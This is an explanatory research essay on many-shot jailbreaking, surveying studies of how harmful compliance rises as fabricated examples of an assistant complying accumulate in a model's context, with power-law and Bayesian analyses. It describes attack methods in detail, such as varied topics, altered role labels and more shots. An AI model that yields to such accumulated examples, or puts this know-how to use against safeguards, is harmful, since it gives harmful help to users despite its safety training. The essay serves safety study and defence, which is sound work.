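# Many-shot jailbreaking and accumulated context: why safety measured one request at a time does not carry over to long histories

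## How a chat model reads a conversation, and what judging each request alone means

Many-shot jailbreaking gets a language model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. (A "jailbreak" is any input that gets around a model's safety training.) The sender puts many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before the real request, and the model continues the pattern. This is one example of how a model's response to a request depends on all the text before it. Refusals can also weaken in a long, ordinary conversation with no attacker. Yet much safety work, both testing and theory, considers requests one at a time.

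### One text, read again at every turn

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. A thousand tokens come to roughly 750 words, according to *A new LLM jailbreaking technique could let users exploit AI models*, an article on the technology news site ITPro. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. Software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

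The context is all the text the model reads before it answers: system instructions, earlier turns, documents and the latest request. The history is the part of the context before the latest request. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, including both the input and the answer. *Context windows*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares the window to a "working memory", separate from the much larger body of text on which the model trained.

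A chat model receives the separate messages on the screen as a single text. Before each answer, software joins the messages and adds markers showing whose message is whose. Most chat models have three roles: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's own answers. Models that use tools may have another role for the results. The markers are tokens too, and each model learns a particular format for them in training. *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's widely used software library, shows two models that share the same base model but mark their turns differently. With the wrong markers, either would perform much worse. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment that changes only the role label on a fixed passage of text, had to record the markers separately for each family of models because the formats differ.

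The software usually finishes by adding a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. This can happen because a chat is, as Hugging Face puts it, "still just a sequence of tokens", and a reply is one way to continue that sequence.

The model also keeps no memory of the conversation between turns. By default, a program that uses Claude has to send the full history with every request, as Anthropic explains in *Using the Messages API*. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless". Both companies can store a conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the old turns are still part of the input, and OpenAI bills for them as such. At the fortieth turn, the context therefore includes the previous thirty-nine, with all the model's answers. If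 each exchange adds 500 tokens and the new question is 25 tokens long, the history is 19,500 tokens and the question is about 1/780 of what the model reads.

This arrangement also means that the history is whatever the sender supplies. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's, which is useful for showing the model a preferred style. A history can therefore be accumulated from turns that took place, or fabricated, meaning it contains turns the sender made up, including supposed model answers. Once the software joins the messages together, both kinds can reach the model as the same sort of text with the same markers.

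### Learning from examples in the context

A long context is useful in large part because of in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from examples in the context without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with translation. A model given a list that pairs "sea" with "mer", "bread" with "pain" and "house" with "maison", and then ends with "tree", will write "arbre" without being told to translate. Each example question with its answer is a shot, so this list has three.

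There, a model could be drawing on French it already knows, with the examples only showing which task to do. Ackerman and Panickssery use a stranger task to check that a model still learns from its context. Each example is a row of sixteen ones and zeros, followed by a row of sixteen words, each either "evens" or "odds". The prompt contains no instructions, so the model has to get the rule from the examples. In the researchers' preliminary tests, adding examples improved performance up to a point.

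Models can pick up behavior from examples in the same way. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a few examples of complying with harmful requests could lead safety-trained models to comply with a new one, even when the examples were on a different topic.

At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's announcement *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). The research paper behind it, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), puts the largest windows a year later at 10 million tokens. Hundreds of examples could now fit into one request, and the paper's experiments tested their effect. Windows of a million tokens have since become common. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for all four of its latest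 models, including the cheapest, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000. A million tokens is about 2,500 pages, based on the figure of about 500 pages for 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window*.

### Refusal, and two ways to measure its failure

After its first training, on a huge body of text, a model will continue almost any kind of writing, including harmful writing. Developers then train it further on conversations in the chat format. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, the model learns to imitate good answers. Next, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the chat model to give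 answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its behaviour before this step. If the people making the choices prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the chat model learns to refuse.

Refusal of this sort is a tendency learned in training, which makes some continuations likely and others unlikely, rather than a rule the model looks up. Companies add separate programs that check inputs and outputs, and these can block an answer regardless of what the model tends to do. Training also leads the model to treat the roles differently. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that the assistant's text in training is usually the model's own acceptable output, whereas the user's text may contain rude words, errors or harmful requests.

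The simplest measure of how well refusal holds up is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. AdvBench, a common test set, has about 500 such requests, and Wei and colleagues reported a rate of 81% on it against the 2023 version of GPT-4. Another program normally decides what counts as an answer, so the rate depends partly on the judge. Anil and colleagues used a classifier that recognises refusals, and Ackerman and Panickssery used two leading language models. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give "safe completions", which *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes as staying as helpful as possible within safety limits. These are sometimes partial or high-level answers, which are neither plain refusals nor successes for the attacker, so judging has probably become harder.

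The attack success rate is also coarse. If a model complies once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 500 requests will almost certainly show a rate of zero, and it will probably still show zero after the danger has grown tenfold. Anil and colleagues therefore also read off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer, and report its negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a harmful request *q*, an answer *a*, and *n* earlier questions with their answers,

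$$
\text{NLL} = -\log P(a \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q),
$$

which they average over many choices of examples and requests. The logarithm is the natural one, so an NLL of 2.3 is a probability of about 10%, and an NLL of 4.6 is about 1%. A higher value for a harmful answer is safer. With *n* = 0 the history is empty, and the formula measures the model's response to the request alone.

NLL is limited too, because it measures the probability of one exact wording. If a harmful answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the whole answer has an NLL of about 5.3, or a probability of half a percent, but the model may be almost certain to comply in some other words. This problem hardly arises for yes-or-no questions. For longer answers, the change in NLL as the history grows is more informative than its level. Levels can also differ between studies because of the unit.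 Ackerman and Panickssery average over the tokens of the answer, which gives much smaller numbers than a total for the whole answer. They treat NLL as a proxy for attack success and check it against the answers the model writes.

### Safety one request at a time

Both measures lead naturally to a definition of a safe model as one that seldom gives harmful answers. To make this exact, let *D* be a fixed distribution of requests, *x* a request from it, and π(· | *x*) the model's distribution of answers to *x*. Let *h*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the answer *y* is harmful and 0 if it is not. The model is safe to level δ if

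$$
\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,h(x, y)\,] \le \delta .
$$

If a request is picked at random from *D* and the model answers it, the probability of a harmful answer is at most δ. This per-request formalism treats requests as independent draws from one distribution and scores each answer alone. The bound applies to an average, so with 1,000 equally likely requests and δ = 0.001, a model may answer one of them harmfully every time and the rest safely, or answer each of them harmfully one time in a thousand.

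Real training methods use this condition. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and then looks for the most helpful chat model whose average harm score stays below a threshold. Harm is scored on a sliding scale, and the 0-or-1 score above is a special case of this. Chittepu and colleagues apply the same constraint by steering the model's choice of answers while keeping its weights fixed. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the constraint as the standard one.

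Chittepu and colleagues choose the strength of their steering using a small sample of prompts, which their proof assumes are independent draws from *D*. They caution that the chosen strength may be sensitive to a mismatch between those prompts and the ones in real use. Long histories are an obvious source of mismatch. In the formula, *x* can stand for a whole context, but the bound is then informative about long histories only if *D* contains them in realistic proportions.

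OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. When someone first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that it would have withheld at the start. This can happen in ordinary use, without an attacker or a fabricated history, and a test that sent only the first message would not detect it.

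History can also change what a request means. A question that looks ordinary by itself may call for caution after earlier signs of distress, as OpenAI explained in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A judge who sees only the last question and its answer would miss the harm. OpenAI reported that new training improved safe responses in its tests of long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails.

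Suppose a developer has shown that a model meets the bound, with a small δ, on requests sent alone. How much does that establish about the same requests at the end of a hundred-turn conversation, or after 256 examples of compliance? If it establishes little, what would the developer have to measure or prove instead?

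## How attack success grows with the number of examples

Anthropic's Claude 2.0, released in 2023, almost never complied with a harmful request that followed four or fewer examples of compliance. After 205 examples, it complied with 39% to 73% of such requests, depending on the subject. Anil and colleagues measured this in the paper that introduced many-shot jailbreaking, and found that compliance rises with the number of examples along a simple curve. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later researchers still start from that curve.

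### From five examples to 256

Every test prompt used a fabricated conversation history. In this basic form, the attack requires developer access to the model, because the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude did not let people insert invented turns.

The researchers used three kinds of test. The first consisted of requests that AI companies' usage policies prohibit, in four areas. The second asked yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and the harmful answer was the one that a person with the trait would give. For the third, they took 568 harmless questions and counted how often the model insulted the person asking. To judge the prohibited requests they used a classifier that agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. These are Claude 2.0's rates of harmful answers in the four areas:

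| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues summarize their Claude 2.0 results by saying that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. This describes the prohibited requests better than the insults, for which the success rate passed 50% with about 8 shots and 90% with 256. For the prohibited requests, the researchers saw no plateau even in their longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. The discrimination column rises by only three points between 128 and 205 shots, which may be chance, so the evidence for continued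 growth comes mostly from the other three columns.

The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B on the psychopathy questions. About 128 shots were enough to make all of these models, and Claude 2.0, give the harmful answers nearly 100% of the time. This shows that the problem was not limited to one developer. But changing a "no" to a "yes" on a personality questionnaire is a much smaller step than writing instructions for a crime, and the researchers give success rates on the prohibited requests only for Claude 2.0.

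A separate part of the team then repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing attacks. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best earlier attack in HarmBench's published results had succeeded 2% of the time on the same model, and asking directly had never worked. Adding other jailbreak methods raised the rate to around 40%. Anil and colleagues call this an unofficial replication, which seems right because it was done within the same team. They also suspect that 31% is an underestimate, because the kinds of harm with the lowest success rates had the fewest examples in the prompts.

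### The power law

Going by the table, Claude 2.0 seems immune up to about 8 shots and then gives way quite suddenly. The NLL changes much more smoothly. On all three kinds of test, the average NLL of the harmful answers fell along a curve of the form

$$
\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K ,
$$

where *n* is the number of shots. *C*, the intercept, sets the height of the curve. If *K* is zero, *C* is simply the NLL after one shot. The exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls, since each doubling of *n* multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). *K* is a floor that the NLL approaches as *n* grows without limit. With *K* = 2.3, the probability of the harmful answer could never rise above about 10%, however many examples came first. With *K* = 0, enough examples would make it almost certain.

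When *K* is zero, log NLL = log *C* − α log *n*, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Anil and colleagues recognised the law because, with enough shots, the points for every model settled onto such a line. A positive *K* would make the line flatten, but this could happen beyond the longest history anyone has tried, so a straight line over a few hundred shots is weak evidence that *K* is exactly zero.

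The formula also breaks down at *n* = 0, where it makes the NLL infinite. In an appendix, the researchers replace *n* with 1 + *n*/*n*<sub>c</sub>, where *n*<sub>c</sub> is another fitted parameter, which keeps the NLL finite at *n* = 0. This version fits well even at small *n*, but they point out that this may be only because it has an extra parameter. The exact shape of the curve is therefore still somewhat uncertain, especially at small *n*, where most safety testing takes place.

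### A worked example

The values *K* = 0, *C* = 8 and α = 0.4 are illustrative and don't describe any real model. With these values, the NLL after one shot is 8, so the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−8), or about 0.03%. After 16 shots, the NLL is 8 × 16^(−0.4) ≈ 2.64 and the probability is about 7%. After 256 shots, the NLL is about 0.87 and the probability is about 42%.

Suppose a developer can make the attack harder by either doubling *C* or halving α. Doubling *C* raises the number of shots needed for the answer to reach 42% from 256 to about 1,450, because multiplying *C* by *r* multiplies the required number of shots by *r*^(1/α), and 2^2.5 is about 5.7. Halving α instead squares the original number, raising it to 65,536.

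| Shots | Original (*C* = 8, α = 0.4) | *C* doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 7% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 256 | 42% | 18% | 7% |
| 1,450 | 65% | 42% | 15% |
| 65,536 | 91% | 83% | 42% |

The top row is closest to a test of requests with little or no history. There, doubling *C* cuts the probability from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 9 million, while halving α makes no difference. At 256 shots, however, the model with half the α is safer than the one with double the *C*. Someone choosing between two models by testing single requests could therefore pick the one that does worse in a long context. This matters in practice because the safety training that Anil and colleagues tried raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged.

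How much each improvement helps depends on the length of the context window. In the longest prompts of the 2024 experiments, a shot took up roughly 300 tokens. At that rate, 1,450 shots take up about 430,000 tokens and fit in a million-token window, while 65,536 shots would need about twenty such windows.

These percentages are the probability of one particular answer, not attack success rates. On the prohibited requests, the NLLs for Claude 2.0 were still in the hundreds at 64 shots. An NLL of 400 is a probability below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, yet at 64 shots the model complied with 14% to 37% of the requests, answering in its own words.

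### Format, model size and topic

On the insult test, Anil and colleagues tried three alternatives to the standard labels that mark who is speaking. Each changed the curve's intercept substantially but left its exponent about the same. The change seemed to help the attacker, possibly because safety training had used only the standard format. In the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads), the unfamiliar labels came to resemble the real "user" and "assistant" labels within the first few shots, which showed that the model was also learning the format from the context. A check that looks only for the usual labels would therefore miss versions of the attack that work at least as well.

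The team compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger ones had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. This is probably because larger models are better at learning from context in general. If so, the attack relies on an ability that developers are trying to improve, and a larger model that does as well as a smaller one on single-request safety tests could be less safe after a few hundred examples.

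The third comparison tested whether the examples must be on the same topic as the request. If so, the attack would be limited, because a person looking for dangerous information often won't have any examples of it. The researchers tested requests for deceptive content after examples from other areas. Examples about discrimination alone did not work, but a set drawn from every area except deception worked about as well as a matching set. For requests in most other areas, mismatched examples lowered the success rate, but the rate still rose with the number of examples. Variety seems to matter most, perhaps because a varied set suggests that the assistant answers everything, while a narrow set also fits a narrow rule such as "this assistant makes discriminatory remarks".

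In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) held the number of harmful examples at eight and varied how many categories of harm they covered. The success rate of text attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from 26% when all eight examples came from one category to 42% when each came from a different one.

### Does the same curve mean the same mechanism?

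Anil and colleagues found power laws in harmless tasks as well. They gave the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 six sets of ordinary questions, on topics including logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the target answers fell with the number of examples in the same way. They hypothesize that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to an unwelcome pattern. If they are right, the attack will be hard to remove without also damaging the in-context learning that users want.

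The matching curves are some evidence for the hypothesis, which predicts them. If jailbreaking worked by an unrelated mechanism, such as confusing the model with an odd input, there would be no particular reason to expect the same smooth decline. But power laws are common, and one with three adjustable parameters can fit many gently falling curves.

The paper's appendix describes two processes that can each produce this pattern and would look the same in the data. In the first, a simplified model of in-context learning, one component averages over all the examples. As *n* grows, the average settles towards its long-run value, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The second process involves the first token of the text, which always receives some of a language model's attention. This share shrinks as examples accumulate, which also adds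 a term proportional to 1/*n*.

The harmful and harmless curves also appear to differ. For two harmless sets of questions, one about common misconceptions and one of school mathematics, a single exponent fit models of every size, and size affected only the floor. In the jailbreak experiments, size affected the exponent. The single-exponent formula also failed on the psychopathy questions. The harmless-task results came from an older family of models, so the comparison is not clean, but a fully shared mechanism should respond to size in the same way on both sides.

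Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the activations of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the end of a fixed harmful request and reduced them to two dimensions chosen to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The request lay among the harmful ones after one harmful example and on the harmless side after 16, with the positions for 2, 4 and 8 examples in order between them. This drift is gradual, like the change in NLL, and starts long before most requests succeed.

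Chen and colleagues interpret each example as acting like a small step of harmful fine-tuning. They describe this as a proof, but the derivation assumes that the steps are small enough for a first approximation to suffice, which is hard to take for granted with hundreds of examples. The drift could also accompany compliance without causing it.

A more direct test is to remove part of the model and see whether the attack still works. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) did this by pruning models (deleting some of their weights) and testing them with 0 to 256 shots. The unmodified models gave more harmful answers as the shots increased, while the harmfulness of answers from two pruned Qwen models stayed almost flat. The comparison most worth making is probably whether pruned models still learn harmless tasks from examples as quickly as before.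 If they do, at least part of what many-shot jailbreaking relies on is separate from in-context learning in general, which would help defenders.

### Later models, and curves that level off

Open models released after the 2024 paper do not all show a steady rise. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, were mainly interested in strengthening the attack, but they also ran the plain version as a baseline. The table gives its success rates on AdvBench's 520 requests, counting a request as a success if any of three attempts worked:

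| Shots | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 34.2% |
| 16 | 16.2% | 7.1% | 34.0% |
| 32 | 31.9% | 8.9% | 32.1% |
| 64 | 45.0% | 10.6% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 41.9% | 11.0% | 32.9% |

Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B peaks at 64 shots. The drop after that is only 16 requests out of 520, but success on the same model also dips on HarmBench, from 43% to 40%. Still, it is safer to conclude that success stopped growing than that it began to fall. The pruning study found a similar pattern in the unmodified version of this model, where success climbed sharply between 8 and 32 shots and then levelled off. On GLM-4-9B, success is already high by 8 shots and hardly changes afterwards, while on Qwen-2.5-7B it rises slowly throughout.

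Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that models of this size can accept long inputs but may not use them well, so later examples add little. If so, the plateau will disappear as models get better at handling long inputs. The second is that developers who knew about many-shot jailbreaking may have trained their models against it, and training on prompts with a particular number of shots could produce a dip near that number. Llama-3.1-8B did have safety training aimed at long contexts. If this explanation is right, training can change the shape of the curve, although perhaps only at the lengths that developers included.

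The choice of judge also affects these curves. The figures above come from a model that decides whether an answer is harmful. When Ma and colleagues instead counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the rate for Qwen-2.5-7B reached 46% at 32 shots and then fell to 35% at 128. Many of these successes were not real, because the model was often writing something harmless and only loosely related to the request. A judge that looks only for harmful content can also count false successes. The pruning study notes that a model that has just read hundreds of harmful exchanges may repeat parts of them without answering the request, and it uses a scoring method meant to avoid counting this as a success.

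The number of examples may be an incomplete measure of what the model has read. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) built contexts of 4 to 128 examples in which the assistant always complied, and varied the share of requests that were harmful. In three of the four open models they tested (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B), compliance with a new harmful request generally rose with the harmful share, which would not happen if the models had learned only that the assistant complies. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, complied at a low rate throughout. Dai and Patel suspect that its developer, OpenAI, had trained it to withstand many-shot attacks.

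They then kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones. This made Llama and Gemma safer. By their fitted formula, 31 added harmless examples roughly halve the odds of compliance, even though the harmful examples came last, nearest to the request. OLMo showed no clear effect, and GPT-OSS became very slightly less safe. So a longer history can make some models safer, depending on what it contains. Length may also matter by itself, since harmless filler can weaken refusals too. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) varied the density, topic and format of the shots in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

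The most recent results for large commercial models at different numbers of examples come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested seven models that accept both images and text. In September 2026 they reported that the attack success rate rose at every step from 0 to 4, 8 and 12 examples, in all seven models and for image, text and mixed attacks. For text attacks, the rate rose from 11% to 29%, 36% and 47% on GPT-5.4, and from 19% to 38%, 40% and 51% on Gemini-3.5. Eight examples had barely any effect on Claude 2.0 for the prohibited requests, so on the face of it the newer models look easier to influence.

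That comparison would be unfair to them, because Zhang and colleagues' examples contained deliberate small distortions of the image or text. Stronger distortions raised the success rate further, so the figures reflect two attacks combined. The requests were also easier to begin with, succeeding 11% and 19% of the time without any examples. The results do show that a handful of examples can still greatly raise the success rate against models from 2026, at least when the examples are also distorted. The mix of harmful and safe examples mattered here too. With two harmful examples among six safe ones, the success rate against GPT-5.4 was 12%, about the same as with no examples.

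The four Qwen models in the study allow a rough check on the effect of model size. With text attacks, the larger models were safer at every number of examples. But between 0 and 12 examples, the attack success rate rose by about 40 points for the two largest models and about 34 for the two smallest. This is compatible with the earlier finding that larger models learn faster from harmful examples, though success rates can't show whether the exponent is larger.

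Zhang and colleagues explain the rise as evidence accumulating in favour of a harmful mode of behaviour. Their formula implies that the rise should eventually level off, but their data don't extend far enough to show where. An ordinary long-context score can't settle this either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists long context as a capability, alongside coding and mathematics, but a model that can use a long input may not still refuse harmful requests at the end of one. A developer would need to measure refusals, and preferably NLL as well, at increasing numbers of examples until the window is full. At 300 tokens each, more than 3,000 examples fit in a million-token window, while the tests on GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5 used at most 12.

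## Why examples in the context can outweigh safety training

Attack success may rise with the number of examples because each one acts as evidence about the kind of text the model is continuing. A safety-trained model initially assigns a very low probability to text in which an assistant helps with harmful requests, but each example of such help in the history raises that probability. Researchers can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to turn this idea into claims they can prove or test.

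### Adding up the evidence

The Bayesian account describes a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component, which refuses harmful requests, and an ill-behaved one, which complies. The components describe the probabilities the model gives to texts and need not be separate parts of the network. Let *w* be the weight of the ill-behaved component in the mixture before any examples.

An example of compliance is more probable under the ill-behaved component than under the well-behaved one. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities measures how much evidence the example provides. If the average evidence per example is *d*, then after *n* examples

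$$
\text{log-odds}(n) = \log\frac{w}{1-w} + n\,d .
$$

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ill-behaved component's weight divided by the well-behaved component's weight, so they are zero when the two are equal. Zhang and colleagues use this formula to explain their results, writing λ for *w* and α for *d*. With the illustrative value *d* = 0.5, the weight of the ill-behaved component grows as follows:

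| Examples | Starting weight one in a million | Starting weight one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | under 0.0001% |
| 20 | 2% | under 0.0001% |
| 28 | 55% | 0.0001% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 55 | over 99.9% | 47% |
| 70 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

If the ill-behaved component starts at one in a million, the two components reach even odds after about 28 examples. If it starts at one in a trillion, they reach even odds after about 55. Making the component a million times rarer only doubles the number of examples needed, because training divides the odds once, while each example multiplies them (by about 1.65 in this case). Halving *d* would also double the number. Tests on single requests depend on the starting point, *w*, and don't measure *d*, just as they reflect the power law's intercept but not its exponent.

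Zhang and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by averaging how often each component gives a harmful answer, using the components' current weights. The success rate then levels off at the ill-behaved component's own rate, which could be well below 100% if a small model's attempts at compliance are often useless. That might explain why Llama-3.1-8B stopped at about 45% on AdvBench. But the formula could fit a plateau at any level, so this plateau is weak evidence for it.

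Safe examples offset harmful ones. With two harmful examples mixed with six safe ones, GPT-5.4 complied about as often as with no examples, so on this account one harmful example carried roughly as much evidence as three safe ones. The account is less convincing on why varied examples work better. Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty for overlap between examples and assume that the penalty is larger when examples come from the same category of harm. Because this assumption already implies that varied examples work better, that result can't confirm the theory.

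### Theorems about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved several theorems from this picture. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes. Their main theorem needs three assumptions:

- The probability that the model gives to any text is *w* times the ill-behaved component's probability plus 1 − *w* times the well-behaved component's, with *w* greater than zero.
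- In text that the ill-behaved component generates, each new sentence provides on average more than *d* of evidence, however long the text already is. Wolf and colleagues call this distinguishability, and write α for *w* and β for *d*.
- After any prompt at all, the ill-behaved component's average score is no higher than some negative number γ.

Under these assumptions, for any margin ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

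$$
\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).
$$

With *d* = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 35 sentences for a starting weight of one in a million and 63 for one in a trillion. These lengths are upper limits, so shorter prompts may have the same effect. The theorem guarantees only that such a prompt exists. A result in the paper's appendix shows that most long enough texts from the ill-behaved component have this effect, if the amount of evidence doesn't vary too widely between texts.

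Good instructions at the start of the context delay the effect but don't prevent it. Wolf and colleagues prove this under several added assumptions: the evidence per sentence has an upper limit *d*<sub>max</sub> and a limited variance, distinguishability holds after any earlier text that ends with a bad sentence, and the ill-behaved component is always the likelier source of a bad sentence. If a developer opens with a well-behaved passage of *L* sentences, the attacker's prompt has to grow by about (*d*<sub>max</sub>/*d*) × *L* sentences, plus an amount that rises with the square root of *L*. Wolf and colleagues estimated *d*<sub>max</sub>/*d* at 1.5 for one version of Llama 2, so against a ten-sentence passage the attacker would need about 20 more sentences for a guarantee that holds with 90% probability.

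The same assumptions apply when the attacker writes only the user's turns in a conversation. Early on, the model will probably refuse, and each refusal joins the history as evidence for the well-behaved component. The attacker has to outweigh these refusals as well as the starting odds, which takes more text in total than a single prompt would. But the attacker can spread that text over many turns, so a cap on the length of each message doesn't rule the attack out. In a fabricated history, the sender also writes the assistant's answers, so there are no refusals to outweigh.

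Choosing the best of several answers helps even less. If the developer generates *N* answers and shows only the one with the best score, the prompt needs (log *N*)/*d* more sentences. For a thousand answers and *d* = 0.5, that is 14 more sentences, while each reply takes a thousand times as much computation to generate.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. For the ill-behaved component, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to express disagreeable attitudes. Across the Llama models and behaviours they examined, they estimated log(1/*w*) at 18 to 30, which puts the starting weight between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. They also estimated that each sentence provides 5 to 20 units of evidence, far more than the 0.5 in the example above, so a few sentences are enough to overcome the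 low starting weight. The chat model became disagreeable after roughly three sentences of disagreeable text, as the researchers had calculated from their estimates. A standard aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

The two measurements were bound to be close, because the calculated length came from how quickly the chat model's probabilities approached those of the ill-behaved copy on the same kind of text. Another limitation is that the test, like the personality questionnaires, involved attitudes, not harmful instructions. The unmodified chat model also had two roles. When it stood for the well-behaved component, its probabilities stayed far from the ill-behaved copy's as the text grew longer, but when it stood for the whole mixture, they converged. The measured distance evidently depends on the set-up, so neither figure is simply a property of Llama 2.

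Zhang and colleagues looked for the two components more directly, in the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B. They recorded activations under various contexts, reduced them to fewer dimensions, and tried fitting one to four clusters. Two clusters gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. But because the contexts differed, the clusters may only reflect two kinds of context, and they don't establish that the model had two ways of behaving from the start.

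The mixture assumption has little content by itself, since anyone can divide any probability distribution into two parts. Wolf and colleagues motivate their division by the sources of the training data, some of which are ruder or more harmful than others. The stronger assumptions are that the ill-behaved part stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable at every length. Their summary of the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework", and those limits exclude some models that occasionally misbehave. A model might, for example, give a harmful answer one time in a million at every turn, whatever the history. The probability of ten harmful answers in a row is then 10⁻⁶⁰, and each additional turn makes an unbroken run a million times less likely. A mixture in which the ill-behaved part has a fixed starting weight can't produce this pattern.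 The theorem therefore doesn't apply to such a model, and a long history wouldn't make its next answer any more likely to be harmful.

Distinguishability can also fail in a way that protects the model. Suppose the first example provides 0.5 units of evidence and each later one provides 10% less than the one before. The total can never exceed 5, but overcoming a starting weight of one in a million requires 13.8. Even with infinitely many examples, the weight of the ill-behaved component would stay below about 0.015%. Wolf and colleagues extend their framework to evidence that declines as a power law, which can still add up without limit if the decline is slow enough. How quickly evidence fades in a real model is therefore central to safety, but it can't be determined from the theorems.

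Fully removing the behaviour would set *w* to zero and make the required length infinite, since no amount of evidence can raise the weight of a component that starts at zero. A developer could not achieve this literally, because a network never gives a sentence exactly zero probability. But the one-in-a-million model shows that it isn't necessary, as long as the probability of harm stops rising with the history. The pruned Qwen models are the closest known approach to this, since their harmfulness stayed almost flat up to 256 shots.

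Safety training might also make each example in the context more effective. When Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the pretrained Llama 2 model, which has had no safety training, their estimate of *d* was a fifth of their estimate for the chat model. They conjecture that training may make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to distinguish. If training cut the starting weight from one in a million to one in a trillion but doubled *d*, the number of examples needed would still be 28.

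### Fitting the account to real curves

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the account into a curve that they could fit to measurements. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the ill-behaved component gives to an example of compliance and *p*₀ the probability that the well-behaved one gives to it. With these two components, the probability of another such example after *n* of them is

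$$
P(n) = \frac{w\,p_1^{\,un+1} + (1-w)\,p_0^{\,un+1}}{w\,p_1^{\,un} + (1-w)\,p_0^{\,un}} ,
$$

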